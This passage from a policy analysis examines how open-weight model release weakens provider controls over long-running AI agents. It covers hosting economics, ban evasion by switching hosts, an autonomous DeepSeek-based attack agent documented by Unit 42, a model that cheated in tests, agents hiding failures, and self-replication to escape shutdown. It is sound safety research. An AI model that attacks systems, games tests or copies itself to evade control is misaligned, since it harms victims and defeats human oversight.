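Not every agent uses 100 million tokens a day, either. An agent that repeated the earlier example of a 30-request turn every half hour would use about 71 million. One that woke just as often but found nothing to do and stopped after one request would use about 1 million. At the average price AISI paid for Opus, the Forrester bill of $25 to $50 a day would buy roughly 30 to 60 million tokens. The Next Web's range would require between 1.2 and 5.9 billion, which is possible for a team of agents but seems implausible for one assistant that manages a calendar.

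### What limits a self-run model

Someone who runs a model at home has no account and no monthly cap, but is still limited by the computer. The first limit is memory, which has to hold the model's weights. Storing each weight in four bits is a common way to shrink a model, with some loss of quality. At that size, a model with 35 billion weights needs about 17.5 gigabytes, which is why the Qwen model in Hugging Face's guide fits on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory.

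The most popular models on OpenRouter can be far larger. StepFun's Step 5 Preview, which led the December ranking, has 600 billion weights, according to OpenRouter, but uses only 27 billion of them for each token. An open-weight model of that size would need about 300 gigabytes of memory at four bits per weight, plus memory for the text being processed. Most operators would need to rent a server with several data-center chips to run it.

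Suppose the server has eight chips with 80 gigabytes each, and each chip rents for $2 an hour. These are illustrative figures, but they give a sense of the scale:

| Route | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Rented server with eight chips | $384 | about $140,000 |
| Home computer drawing 200 watts, at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour | $0.96 | about $350 |

The home figure covers only electricity, not the computer, yet it isn't much lower than the $434 a year for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a far larger model. Running a single agent on the rented server costs several times as much as using Claude Opus, because a commercial host can share its machines among many customers. An operator would need more than eight busy agents on the server to bring the cost per agent below GLM-5.2's API price, and more than 320 to bring it below DeepSeek's, if one server could handle that many.

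Someone who only wants a cheap agent therefore has little reason to run a large model privately. The people with the strongest reasons to do so care about privacy, have been banned by providers, or have enough agents to keep a server busy.

Speed is the other limit. An agent that uses 100 million tokens a day needs a machine that can process nearly 1,200 tokens a second around the clock. At 500 tokens a second, the same work would take more than two days, though caching would help here too. An agent on the slower machine can still run indefinitely, but it gets less done each day.

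Small models also do worse work. *RealClawBench* (2026) tested 14 models on tasks taken from real OpenClaw sessions. The two cheapest, the open-weight models Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 120B, both scored more than 20 percentage points below the best. Gemma is about the size that fits on a good home computer. But more expensive models didn't always do better, and several mid-priced ones offered the best results for their cost.

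Running a model on one's own hardware removes an accidental safeguard of metered pricing. A forgotten agent on prepaid credit stops when the credit runs out, and a $500 bill would remind most people to turn an agent off. A small model on a home computer adds about a dollar a day to the electricity bill, so its operator might not notice for months.

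## Open-weight models served by a company

Running a large model privately is expensive, so an operator who wants to use one will usually pay a company that already runs it. That company can restrain the agent much as Anthropic can with Claude, but the model's developer no longer chooses which companies serve the model. If the license allows it, anyone with enough hardware can offer the model without asking the developer.

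### How much use goes through a company

Open-weight models make up a large and growing share of the traffic that companies can measure. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analyzed over 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter and found that open-weight models' share had grown to about a third by late 2025. The share was about 60% by mid-June 2026, and Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, gives 69% for a mid-2026 snapshot.

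Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports a similar shift on a service that routes businesses' requests to AI companies. Open-weight models' share of the service's tokens rose from 11% in April to 36% in July, counting only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai serving their own models. These four developers could therefore have monitored the requests themselves.

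Other companies specialize in hosting models they didn't develop. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* gives two hosts' own figures. Together AI says its traffic grew from about 30 billion to more than 400 trillion tokens a month in nine months. That is an increase of more than 13,000 times, so the starting figure looks suspiciously low. Fireworks says it serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day. At that rate, it handles more tokens in three days than the OpenRouter dataset contained, so the marketplaces show only a small part of hosted use.

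None of these figures cover models that people run themselves. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, points out that models with fewer than 15 billion weights run well on ordinary computers, which means much of their use may never go through a marketplace.

SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports on a survey of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications in May 2026. Of these, 79% used open models, 71% used closed models, and half used both. Only 51% of the open-model users ran those models in a finished product, compared with 63% for closed models. Few open-model users complained about the models' performance. Their common complaints were about deployment, maintenance and infrastructure, which are mostly problems for people who run models themselves. This suggests that many respondents had tried doing so, but the survey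 doesn't show how many had chosen a hosting company instead.

The most direct evidence about self-run models is *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS (a security company's research team) and the internet-scanning company Censys. Over 293 days of searching the public internet, they found 175,108 machines in 130 countries running Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models. The Hacker News (2026) reported that a little over 30% of the machines were in China.

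About 48% of the machines offered tool calling, which an agent needs. But many were rarely online. SentinelLABS saw 36% of them only once, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. The most common models had between 8 and 14 billion weights, far fewer than the models that lead OpenRouter's rankings.

By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. The scan therefore missed everyone who kept that default, which is probably the great majority of users.

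If all 175,108 machines the scan found had processed 500 tokens a second around the clock, which is probably far more than they did, they would have handled about 7.6 trillion tokens a day, less than a fifth of what Fireworks alone says it serves. The machines the scan missed could change this comparison a great deal, especially if some belong to companies with large private servers. Hosting companies probably handle most use of the largest open-weight models, while small models may run mostly on people's own computers, but nobody seems to have measured the split.

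### An attack agent on DeepSeek's own service

In July 2026 Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking hacker who had set up an attack agent. The agent used a DeepSeek model in the Hermes scaffold and took orders from the hacker over Telegram. Researchers learned about it because, while following one of those orders, the agent started a file server in the wrong folder and exposed the hacker's keys, target lists and session logs to the internet.

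The logs from May 7 show that the agent needed little supervision. Unit 42 recovered an initial task and no further instructions. The agent chose a recently disclosed software flaw, found 84 systems that might have it, and identified one as vulnerable. Its attack failed because of how the owner had configured the system. The agent then decided this product wasn't worth more effort, compared ten product families, and picked another target.

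This time there were 25,209 candidate systems in China. The agent sampled about 100 of them, checked about 40 and found three running vulnerable versions, but the pages it needed to attack required a login. It scanned more than 50 others before the log ended and didn't break into any of them.

The hacker had more success working by hand than with the agent. The hacker stole data from three organizations and ran commands on 11 other systems, all manually. The campaign's total of more than 460 attempted targets includes both the agent's attempts and manual ones. There may have been more victims, because the hacker had deleted one list of targets before the researchers arrived.

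Unit 42 argues that the agent came close to breaking in, since targets with weaker settings would have been vulnerable. That is plausible, but the evidence shows only that the agent could choose and pursue targets by itself.

Accounts differ on whether closed models refused the hacker's requests. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) says, in a summary marked as AI-generated, that Western platforms refused offensive tasks and that the agent compromised systems. Unit 42 is more cautious, writing that the Western providers' controls "likely limited their effectiveness" for autonomous attacks and that this likely led the hacker to a more permissive model.

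The evidence is much stronger for OpenAI than for Anthropic. OpenAI confirmed to the researchers that its safeguards had refused requests. After repeated attempts, and before the researchers shared their findings, it had also disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign. There were signs that the hacker had used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to develop attacks, but no chat logs survived.

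The recovered Claude Code history contains only ten entries: connection tests, checks of the model and one request to install software. None of them shows the hacker asking for an attack or Claude refusing one. Unit 42 also says the light use of both tools fits someone comparing products. DeepSeek may have been cheaper, or easier to use from mainland China, where the hacker had to reach the American tools through a proxy.

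The agent sent its requests directly to DeepSeek's API, which is the most important detail for judging what open release adds. DeepSeek could have seen the task, the search for targets and the failed attacks, and it could have closed the account. It could have taken the same steps as OpenAI, but Unit 42 doesn't report that it took any.

If DeepSeek had run the same service but kept its weights secret, the session could have gone the same way. The case is good evidence that a permissive provider is useful to an attacker, but very weak evidence about the effect of publishing weights. The hacker had also set up Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax models, again through a company's API.

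The model's open weights might have mattered if DeepSeek had banned the hacker, who could then have looked for another company selling the same model or rented a server to run it.

### Which models attackers choose

Other Chinese hackers seem to prefer DeepSeek too. In August 2026, NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reported findings from the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5, which had obtained scripts and logs from groups affiliated with the Chinese government. TeamT5 says such groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and to develop malicious software. The increase may have had other causes as well.

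TeamT5's researchers said DeepSeek is popular because it performs well, costs little to run, has relatively weak safeguards against hacking and can be customized. They said Western models were highly sought after, but their safeguards took much more effort to get around. The researchers couldn't always tell which model a group had used.

Price seems to matter a lot. TeamT5 had recorded no incident involving Kimi K3, a more capable open-weight model, and thought it was too expensive for hackers. In Vercel's data, Kimi K3 did cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek. But Moonshot had released Kimi K3 only in mid-July, so hackers had had little time to adopt it and researchers even less to catch them.

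Of the reasons TeamT5 gave, customization is most closely tied to published weights. A cheap closed model with weak safeguards would have the other advantages. NDTV didn't report whether the groups used DeepSeek's API, another host or their own machines, so its story doesn't show how much they gained from having the weights.

Hackers used closed models too. The group Slime22, posing as an engineer doing a security test, used Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems. GTG-1002 had told Claude much the same story a year earlier. The security firm CyCraft found that a company selling hacking software had used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. Deepwatch, another security firm, describes a suspected Chinese state-sponsored campaign that used the open-weight model DeepSeek for reasoning and Claude Code to carry out the work.

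### What a host could do

Most of the technology for restraining hosted models already exists. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or control a model while people are using it. Fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial use at a major provider. Ansari warns that this holds only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. The paper rates none of the twenty as adequate against a state that runs the model itself.

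A host has more control over how a model is used than a developer that has only published its weights. Further training can remove a model's own refusals, but Ansari notes that controls outside the model can survive. If a customer brings a host a version of GLM that never refuses anything, the host can still filter requests, keep records and close the account.

This matters because many customers alter their models. Fireworks says more than 95% of its traffic comes from models specialized on customers' own data. Most of those customers presumably use them for ordinary work such as sorting invoices or answering support calls, but a host can't assume that an altered model will behave as the developer's original did.

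A host's terms of service can also be stricter than the model's license. A company selling access to GLM-5.2 can forbid harassment, even though the model's MIT license doesn't, and can cut off customers who break the rule.

Identity checks are harder. Ansari points out that proposals for them were designed for the few large customers who rent computing power to train models. Hosts receive enormous numbers of small requests, many of them from software. At the price AISI found for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an agent using 100 million tokens a day brings in about $36 a month. Even an hour of staff time spent checking that customer would probably lose the host money for the month. The host could check only customers whose activity looked suspicious, as Anthropic does, but it would first have to monitor activity.

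Tse and colleagues expect identity checks and usage monitoring to move from developers to downstream companies and the sites that distribute weights. For models of intermediate risk, their framework requires safeguards from hosting platforms as well as developers. Z.ai helped write it, so at least one major open-weight developer accepts in principle that the safety of its releases depends partly on hosts. But the framework leaves open who is responsible when someone modifies a model to cause harm. Tse and colleagues also acknowledge that restrictions on the original model often disappear when people upload altered versions.

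A closed developer can choose its partners and write monitoring requirements into their contracts. A developer that uses the MIT license has much less leverage, because hosts don't need its permission. It can still help willing hosts by giving them a filter and telling them what misuse looks like on its own service. Hosts could warn the developer in return, as OpenAI warned Anthropic about the Kenyan operation. A developer that wanted more control could make monitoring a license condition for commercial hosts, though it would then have to find and sue those that didn't comply.

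Hosts' safety practices probably vary a good deal. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's name doesn't tell customers enough about what they are buying, because hosts offer the same model with different speeds, length limits and safety layers. They measured prices and performance but didn't test refusals. Because safety layers differ, a safety test of DeepSeek on one host may reveal little about how another would treat the same request. Testing both hosts still wouldn't show how quickly either company closes harmful accounts.

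### Changing hosts

If companies that host open-weight models policed their customers as well as the best closed providers do, they could again restrain most of the agents that need a large model. Hosts have to advertise and take payments, so a government could find and regulate them far more easily than it could regulate everyone who has downloaded the weights.

An operator banned by one host may be able to move to another. AI Ping, the service whose data Li and colleagues used, listed 29 providers in the last quarter of 2025, and 24 of them offered at least one DeepSeek model. Customers also often change models for ordinary reasons. Vercel says switching takes one line of code on its service, and three quarters of its busier teams changed at least a tenth of their mix of models between June and July.

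Suppose that each of 24 hosts takes ten days to notice and ban a harmful agent, and the operator then needs one day to move it to another host. Over 100 days, the agent runs for 91. If all the hosts shared and enforced each other's bans, it would run for 10. But if 23 hosts shared bans and the other never banned anyone, the operator could move the agent there after the first ban and run it for 99 days. This is longer than the 91 days without any sharing because the operator has to move only once.

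Publishing weights therefore weakens bans even when every agent runs on a company's servers. If Anthropic bans a user, that person has to return to Claude under another identity or switch to a different model. A user banned by one DeepSeek host can go to another under the same name and run the same model, where the agent's instructions will work as before. As with refusals, the effect of a ban depends mostly on the most permissive provider, which may be in a country whose government has no interest in the problem.

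Shared bans would also have drawbacks. If one host banned an operator by mistake, that operator would lose access to all 24, and hosts would have to exchange information about their customers. They might reasonably share bans for attacks on computer networks but not tell each other about a customer whose agent wrote rude blog posts.

An operator can also avoid hosts by running the model themselves. The cost of a suitable server would stop most hobbyists from doing this with a large model, but not a government or a profitable criminal group. Strict hosts would still stop people who can't afford a server, and would force the rest to spend more.

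Attackers can also avoid having a provider more cheaply by using other people's machines. SentinelLABS warns that they can send work to exposed Ollama machines without logging in, leaving the owners to pay for the electricity. It found at least 201 machines with standard instructions that remove the model's safety rules. Most of the exposed machines run small models, which are better suited to writing spam than to running an agent like the one Unit 42 found. The owners can also turn the machines off or close them to outsiders at any time.

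### What only self-running removes

The table compares the restraints that are possible when a company hosts an open-weight model with those that remain when the operator runs it.

| Restraint | A company hosts the model | The operator runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | Remain unless someone has altered the model | Remain unless someone has altered the model |
| Filters outside the model | The host can apply them | Only the operator can apply them |
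| Monitoring of requests | The host can monitor them | No outside company sees them in the ordinary course |
| Records after an incident | The host may have them | Only the operator may have them |
| Closing the account | The host can do it, but the operator may find another host | There is no model account to close |
| Price and usage limits | The host sets them | The hardware and its running costs set them |

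When a hacker runs an open-weight model themselves, no outside company can filter requests, notice a pattern over several weeks or keep a record. In the DeepSeek case, the researchers had the logs only because the agent accidentally exposed them. If it hadn't, DeepSeek might still have had a record of the requests. With a self-run model, the only copy would have been on the hacker's machine.

The owner of a rented machine could still switch it off, and about 32% of the machines in the SentinelLABS study were on the largest cloud companies' networks. A similar share were on telephone and home internet networks, where often nobody has that power. The researchers couldn't classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the machines, depending on the method.

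In the invented example of 1,000 operators, the open release added 38,000 agent-days because all 400 operators whom closed providers had refused or stopped could move to the open model. If hosts refused and stopped the same operators as the closed providers did, and shared their bans, only operators who could run the model themselves would add agent-days. If a tenth of the refused operators and a tenth of the stopped operators could do so, the addition would fall to 3,800 agent-days. If one capable host accepted everyone, the addition would return to 38,000.

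## Withdrawing a model, and how long closed restraint lasts

Refusals, bans and usage limits act on one agent or account at a time. The developer of a closed model can also act on every agent that uses it, by changing or withdrawing the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up this power permanently. But withdrawing a closed model keeps an ability out of reach only until somebody publishes an equally good open-weight model, which in 2026 has usually taken two to seven months.

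### Patching, restricting and retiring a model

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can still update safety filters, revoke access or shut the model down after release (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). If the developer discovers that agents built on the model start hiding their failures after several weeks, it can train a corrected version and serve that in place of the old one. Every agent will then get the fix with its next request. If the fix takes too long, the developer can limit the model to customers it trusts, or retire it.

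Z.ai doesn't have these options with GLM-5.3. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found the model sometimes violated instructions in tests. Z.ai can train a better-behaved successor, and many people will probably switch to it, but the copies of GLM-5.3 already downloaded will go on behaving as they do now. Even if Z.ai deleted its download page, anyone with a copy could upload the files again.

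Tse and colleagues call open releases "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can withdraw them afterwards. They also warn that when many applications depend on a few open models, one unfixed flaw can make all those applications fail in similar ways.

People who rely on a model often want it to be permanent. AISI counts it as a benefit of open weights that providers can't change or retire a model people are using. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) describes Z.ai using this as a selling point, since access to a closed model depends on both the company and the government of the country where it operates. A brief news summary, PulseAugur's *Z.ai releases open-weight GLM-5.2 coding model amid government clampdown*, reports that the US government had taken Claude Fable 5 offline shortly before. If so, the withdrawal didn't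 last, because the September edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gave a list price for Fable 5. Since a closed model can be restored, a company or government can withdraw one on a suspicion and check afterwards.

Withdrawing a model is a poor way to stop a single agent. If one customer's agent defames somebody, the developer can cut off that agent's access by closing the account, while retiring the model would also stop thousands of harmless agents. Withdrawal makes more sense when the model itself is the source of the danger. For example, a jailbreak might work on almost any request and get past every filter the developer tries, or agents with harmless goals might keep causing the same kind of damage.

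### What happens to the agents

When a developer retires a closed model, the agent's next request fails. The operator can switch to another model, as after a ban, but a weaker model could get stuck on steps that the old one handled, and a more cautious one could refuse them. The effect of withdrawal is therefore the difference between the old model and the best one the operator can still get.

An agent built on open weights doesn't have to change. If the operator's machine fails or a host drops the model, the operator, or anyone else with the agent's files, can restart it from another copy of the weights, and it will behave as it did before. The operator of MJ Rathbun deleted the agent's virtual machine, which seems to have ended it. Somebody who had saved its files could recreate it five years from now if it had run entirely on an open-weight model, but nobody outside the developer could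 if it had run on a closed model that the developer had since retired.

This difference is real but easy to exaggerate. An agent that harasses someone can keep doing so after switching to a different model. Being able to restart the identical model matters most when every alternative is weaker or refuses the work.

### Could an agent copy itself?

In these examples, the operator has to restart the agent. A more worrying possibility is that an agent sets up copies of itself on other machines, so that switching off one machine no longer stops it.

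RepliBench, a set of tests that AISI published in April 2025, covers separate abilities an agent would need to replicate itself, such as obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of a model's weights, and keeping a copy running. With ten attempts per task, the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of success in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, or 9 of 20 when AISI counted only the hardest version of each. Models had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

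Models have improved a lot since then, so these scores probably understate what current ones can do. But passing the pieces separately is easier than putting them together outside a test. The scores also measure whether a model can copy itself when asked, not whether an agent with some other goal would try to, or how soon a company renting out machines would notice.

RepliBench treats getting a model's weights as an obstacle, but it isn't one for an open-weight model. An agent running on Claude could copy its scaffold and memory to another server, but the copy would still have to send requests to Anthropic, which could refuse requests from both the original and the copy. An agent running on GLM-5.3 could also download the whole model.

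The agent would also need somewhere to run the model. Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a model in the three-trillion-parameter class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). At four bits each, that many parameters, or weights, take up about 1,500 gigabytes, which would fill more than two of the eight-chip servers that cost $384 a day in the earlier example. Renting three would cost about $1,150 a day for each copy. An agent that can't earn or steal that much couldn't keep the largest models running, though it could run a smaller one far more cheaply.

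Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. That is defensible, but there would be little evidence yet either way, because although RepliBench scores models, nobody seems to have measured how much more easily an agent could copy itself when the weights are free to download.

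### How far open models trail at hacking

The capability lag is the time between a closed model's release and the release of an equally capable open-weight model. AISI's July 2026 study measured this lag for hacking. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both candidates for the best open-weight hacking model when they were released.

The models first attempted 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak cryptography. AISI rated 18 of the tasks as suited to a technical person with little security experience, 25 to an apprentice, 19 to a practitioner and 8 to an expert with at least ten years' experience. Models got five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched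 Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI's other test is closer to what a long-running agent does. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The agent starts with a foothold in the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released slightly less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best closed model even at release.

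AISI put the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025. AISI trusts the network result less than the results on narrow tasks because the network result is based on only a few simulated networks. These networks also have no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

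GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan. If it didn't know how to attack a particular system, we can infer little about how well it would run an online shop. But if it lost track of its plan after hours of work, any open-ended agent built on it is likely to have the same weakness.

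Some evidence supports the second explanation, though it comes from a different model. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap between Kimi K3 and the best closed models more to reliability over long operations and the ability to adapt after setbacks than to basic security knowledge. Closed models would then have their biggest advantage in the kind of work that open-ended agents do. That advantage may not last. On one of Irregular's sets of long tasks, every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models began solving some of the tasks in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did the same a few months later.

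A joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) also tested Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones". Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the entire attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. In 41 tasks that involved building attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

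GLM-5.3 followed in August. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that it scored as well on an index of many hacking benchmarks as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. Even with that lag, the model was very capable. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that it could work backwards from published fixes to attacks on software whose users hadn't yet received the fixes.

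The newest result is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. On three new simulated networks with stronger defenses, the model performed about as well as Mythos 5, which represented the best closed models of June, though neither completed the hardest network. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held since July while both had become more capable.

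### The lag in other kinds of work

Most open-ended agents don't hack anything, so the lag in general ability matters too. It seems to be somewhat shorter. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on a general index from Epoch AI, which had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from the release of the first public closed model with an equal or better score to the release of each major open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on November 4. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on December 1.

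| What the comparison covers | Open-weight model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI |
| Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| Combined hacking benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| New simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months | AISI |
| General ability | Average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
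| General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | Raschka |
| Length of task an agent can complete | Estimate from a trend | 4.4 months | Mozilla |

The last row is the most relevant to agents. It uses data from METR, a nonprofit that rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Mozilla estimates that closed models can handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours and that open models reach that level about four months later. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's. Lyptus Research found a similar lag of 5.7 months for the length of hacking tasks, according to The Decoder.

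Public benchmarks may overstate open models' abilities. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a private test CAISI used, which has models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, against 61% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 came much closer on a well-known public benchmark, where developers can prepare for the questions, scoring 75% against 87% for Opus 4.8 and 81% for GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 seems considerably better. KrASIA reports that it ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on an outside test of difficult software projects.

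An opposite bias makes the lag look longer than it is. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to pass a given score has often been a little lucky. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so a closed model is more likely to get the lucky early pass.

The same analysis separates the lag measured after an open model catches up from the lag expected when a closed model is released, which people tend to confuse. In early 2025, DeepSeek R1 passed a score that OpenAI's o1-preview had first passed 4.3 months before. Anyone could calculate that lag once R1 was out, but nobody knew how long it would be when OpenAI released o1-preview. A company deciding how much to invest in safeguards for a new closed model needs to know how long its lead will last, and it has only past lags to go on.

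Those can mislead when a model makes an unusual leap. AISI warned in July that its results didn't predict how soon open models would match the jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the existing trend. An open model that followed the old trend four to seven months behind would have needed 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview. The result for Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that open models have been faster than that, although it comes from different tests and a later Mythos model.

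### How long the restraint lasts

A closed provider can deny someone an ability only while no open-weight model has it. If open-weight models lag a closed model by *L* days and the provider permanently bans an agent *s* days after the closed model's release, the ban keeps the agent from working at that level for at most *L* − *s* days.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026. Z.ai published GLM-5.2, which matched it on AISI's narrow tasks, 131 days later, on June 16. Suppose an operator started a hacking agent on Opus 4.6 on March 1, planning to run it for a year, and Anthropic permanently banned the operator on March 11.

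| Period | What the agent does | Days |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 to March 10 | Runs on Opus 4.6 | 10 |
| March 11 to June 15 | Has no model this good | 97 |
| June 16 to February 28, 2027 | Runs on GLM-5.2 | 258 |

The ban would have prevented 355 days of hacking if there were no open model, but it prevents only 97 with GLM-5.2 available. The open release therefore adds 258 agent-days for this one operator. If the lag had been ten months, as it sometimes was in 2025, the agent would have been idle for 269 days.

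The example assumes that the operator can pay for GLM-5.2 and can't get back onto a closed service. It also assumes that GLM-5.2 is a full substitute, but its stall at step 11 suggests it wasn't one for long attacks. An operator who waited instead for Kimi K3, whose weights were due by July 27, would have lost up to 138 days.

Few operators would stop in the meantime, because they could use a weaker open model from March 11. The ban therefore denies them only the extra ability of Opus 4.6, which makes little difference to many harmful agents. An agent that posts insults or fake reviews doesn't need a model from this year, since open-weight models have written fluently enough for that work for years. For such agents, closed providers' restraints now matter mainly when the operator would find an open model inconvenient or expensive.

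At the other extreme, some attacks require the newest models. For these, a lag of four to seven months gives defenders time to use the closed model to find and fix flaws before attackers can freely use a comparable open one. AISI considers this one of the main reasons to measure the lag. How much harm the delay prevents depends on whether defenders use that time.

### When the best closed model isn't on sale

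So far we have compared an open model with a closed one that anyone can buy. Sometimes the best closed model isn't available to the public. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, through a program called Project Glasswing. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

If an open model matches a withheld one before any model on sale does, its release gives operators an ability that no company was selling. In the example of 1,000 operators, closed providers already supplied 62,000 agent-days, and an equally capable open model raised that to 100,000. Suppose the open model matches a withheld model and does twice as much harm per day as anything on sale. If everyone switches to it, the total rises to the equivalent of 200,000 ordinary agent-days, an addition of 138,000. If a company had already been selling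 a closed model of that ability, and policing it as in the original example, the baseline would have been 124,000 and the addition 76,000. Withholding the closed model therefore increases the marginal risk attributed to the open release, because it reduces the harm that was possible beforehand.

Withholding a model keeps its abilities from the public only as long as competitors also hold back. OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5 through its API on April 23, the same month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. CAISI found that, with the providers' filters switched off, GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview on a set of hacking puzzles (71% to 66%), while Mythos Preview was clearly better at building working attacks (57% to 41%). The public could therefore soon buy much of the withheld ability, but with OpenAI's filters and monitoring.

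Companies can also limit a model to approved customers instead of selling it to everyone or withholding it. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organizations to register before using their best models for exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. An approved security firm can already use these closed models, but an operator who wouldn't pass the checks can't. The same open release can therefore have a high marginal risk from such operators and almost none from approved firms.

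Withheld models also make the published lags hard to interpret. Raschka counts only models that the public could use and notes that laboratories may have privately reached the same scores earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag is a fair estimate of how long ordinary customers had access to a better closed model, but the laboratories may have had one for longer.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

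A developer can't withdraw an open model that proves dangerous, so it has to judge the danger before release. OpenAI made one of the most thorough attempts to do this before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues argued that testing the model as released would be inadequate because attackers could modify it. They therefore trained gpt-oss, as an attacker might, to be as dangerous as they could make it.

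They assumed an attacker with real expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. First they trained the model to comply with harmful requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero and preserved its general abilities. Then they trained it further in hacking, and in biology with a web browser.

The altered model mostly scored at or below o3 in biology, and it also fell short of o3 in hacking. OpenAI had rated o3, its closed model, below its "High" level of danger. The altered model generally did better in biology than open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, but on most tests one of those models came close to the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little biological capability without significantly advancing what was already possible,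 and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

The comparisons affect that conclusion in both directions. Wallace and colleagues gave the rival open models no harmful training, so they underestimated what attackers could already do with those models and made gpt-oss look worse. But they also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that didn't refuse anything, as a stand-in for what an attacker might get through jailbreaks. That assumes OpenAI's safeguards on its closed models stop nobody, which is reasonable for a single answer about biology but not for an agent that needs the model for months.

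They also didn't test self-improvement, the remaining danger OpenAI tracks. They thought gpt-oss was far from a worrying level and that a little more training wouldn't change this. Some of the hacking tests involved small simulated networks, but none resembled an agent left running for months.

A harder problem for this kind of test is that, before release, testers can only guess how far other people will develop a model from its published weights. Z.ai says *GLM-5.3* has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and that all of its improvement came from further training. It more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores at exploiting flaws, and its hacking ability grew faster than Z.ai had expected. Z.ai had already published GLM-5.2's weights in June, so anyone with enough skill and computing power could have attempted something similar, though few attackers could match Z.ai's resources.

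### Delaying the irreversible step

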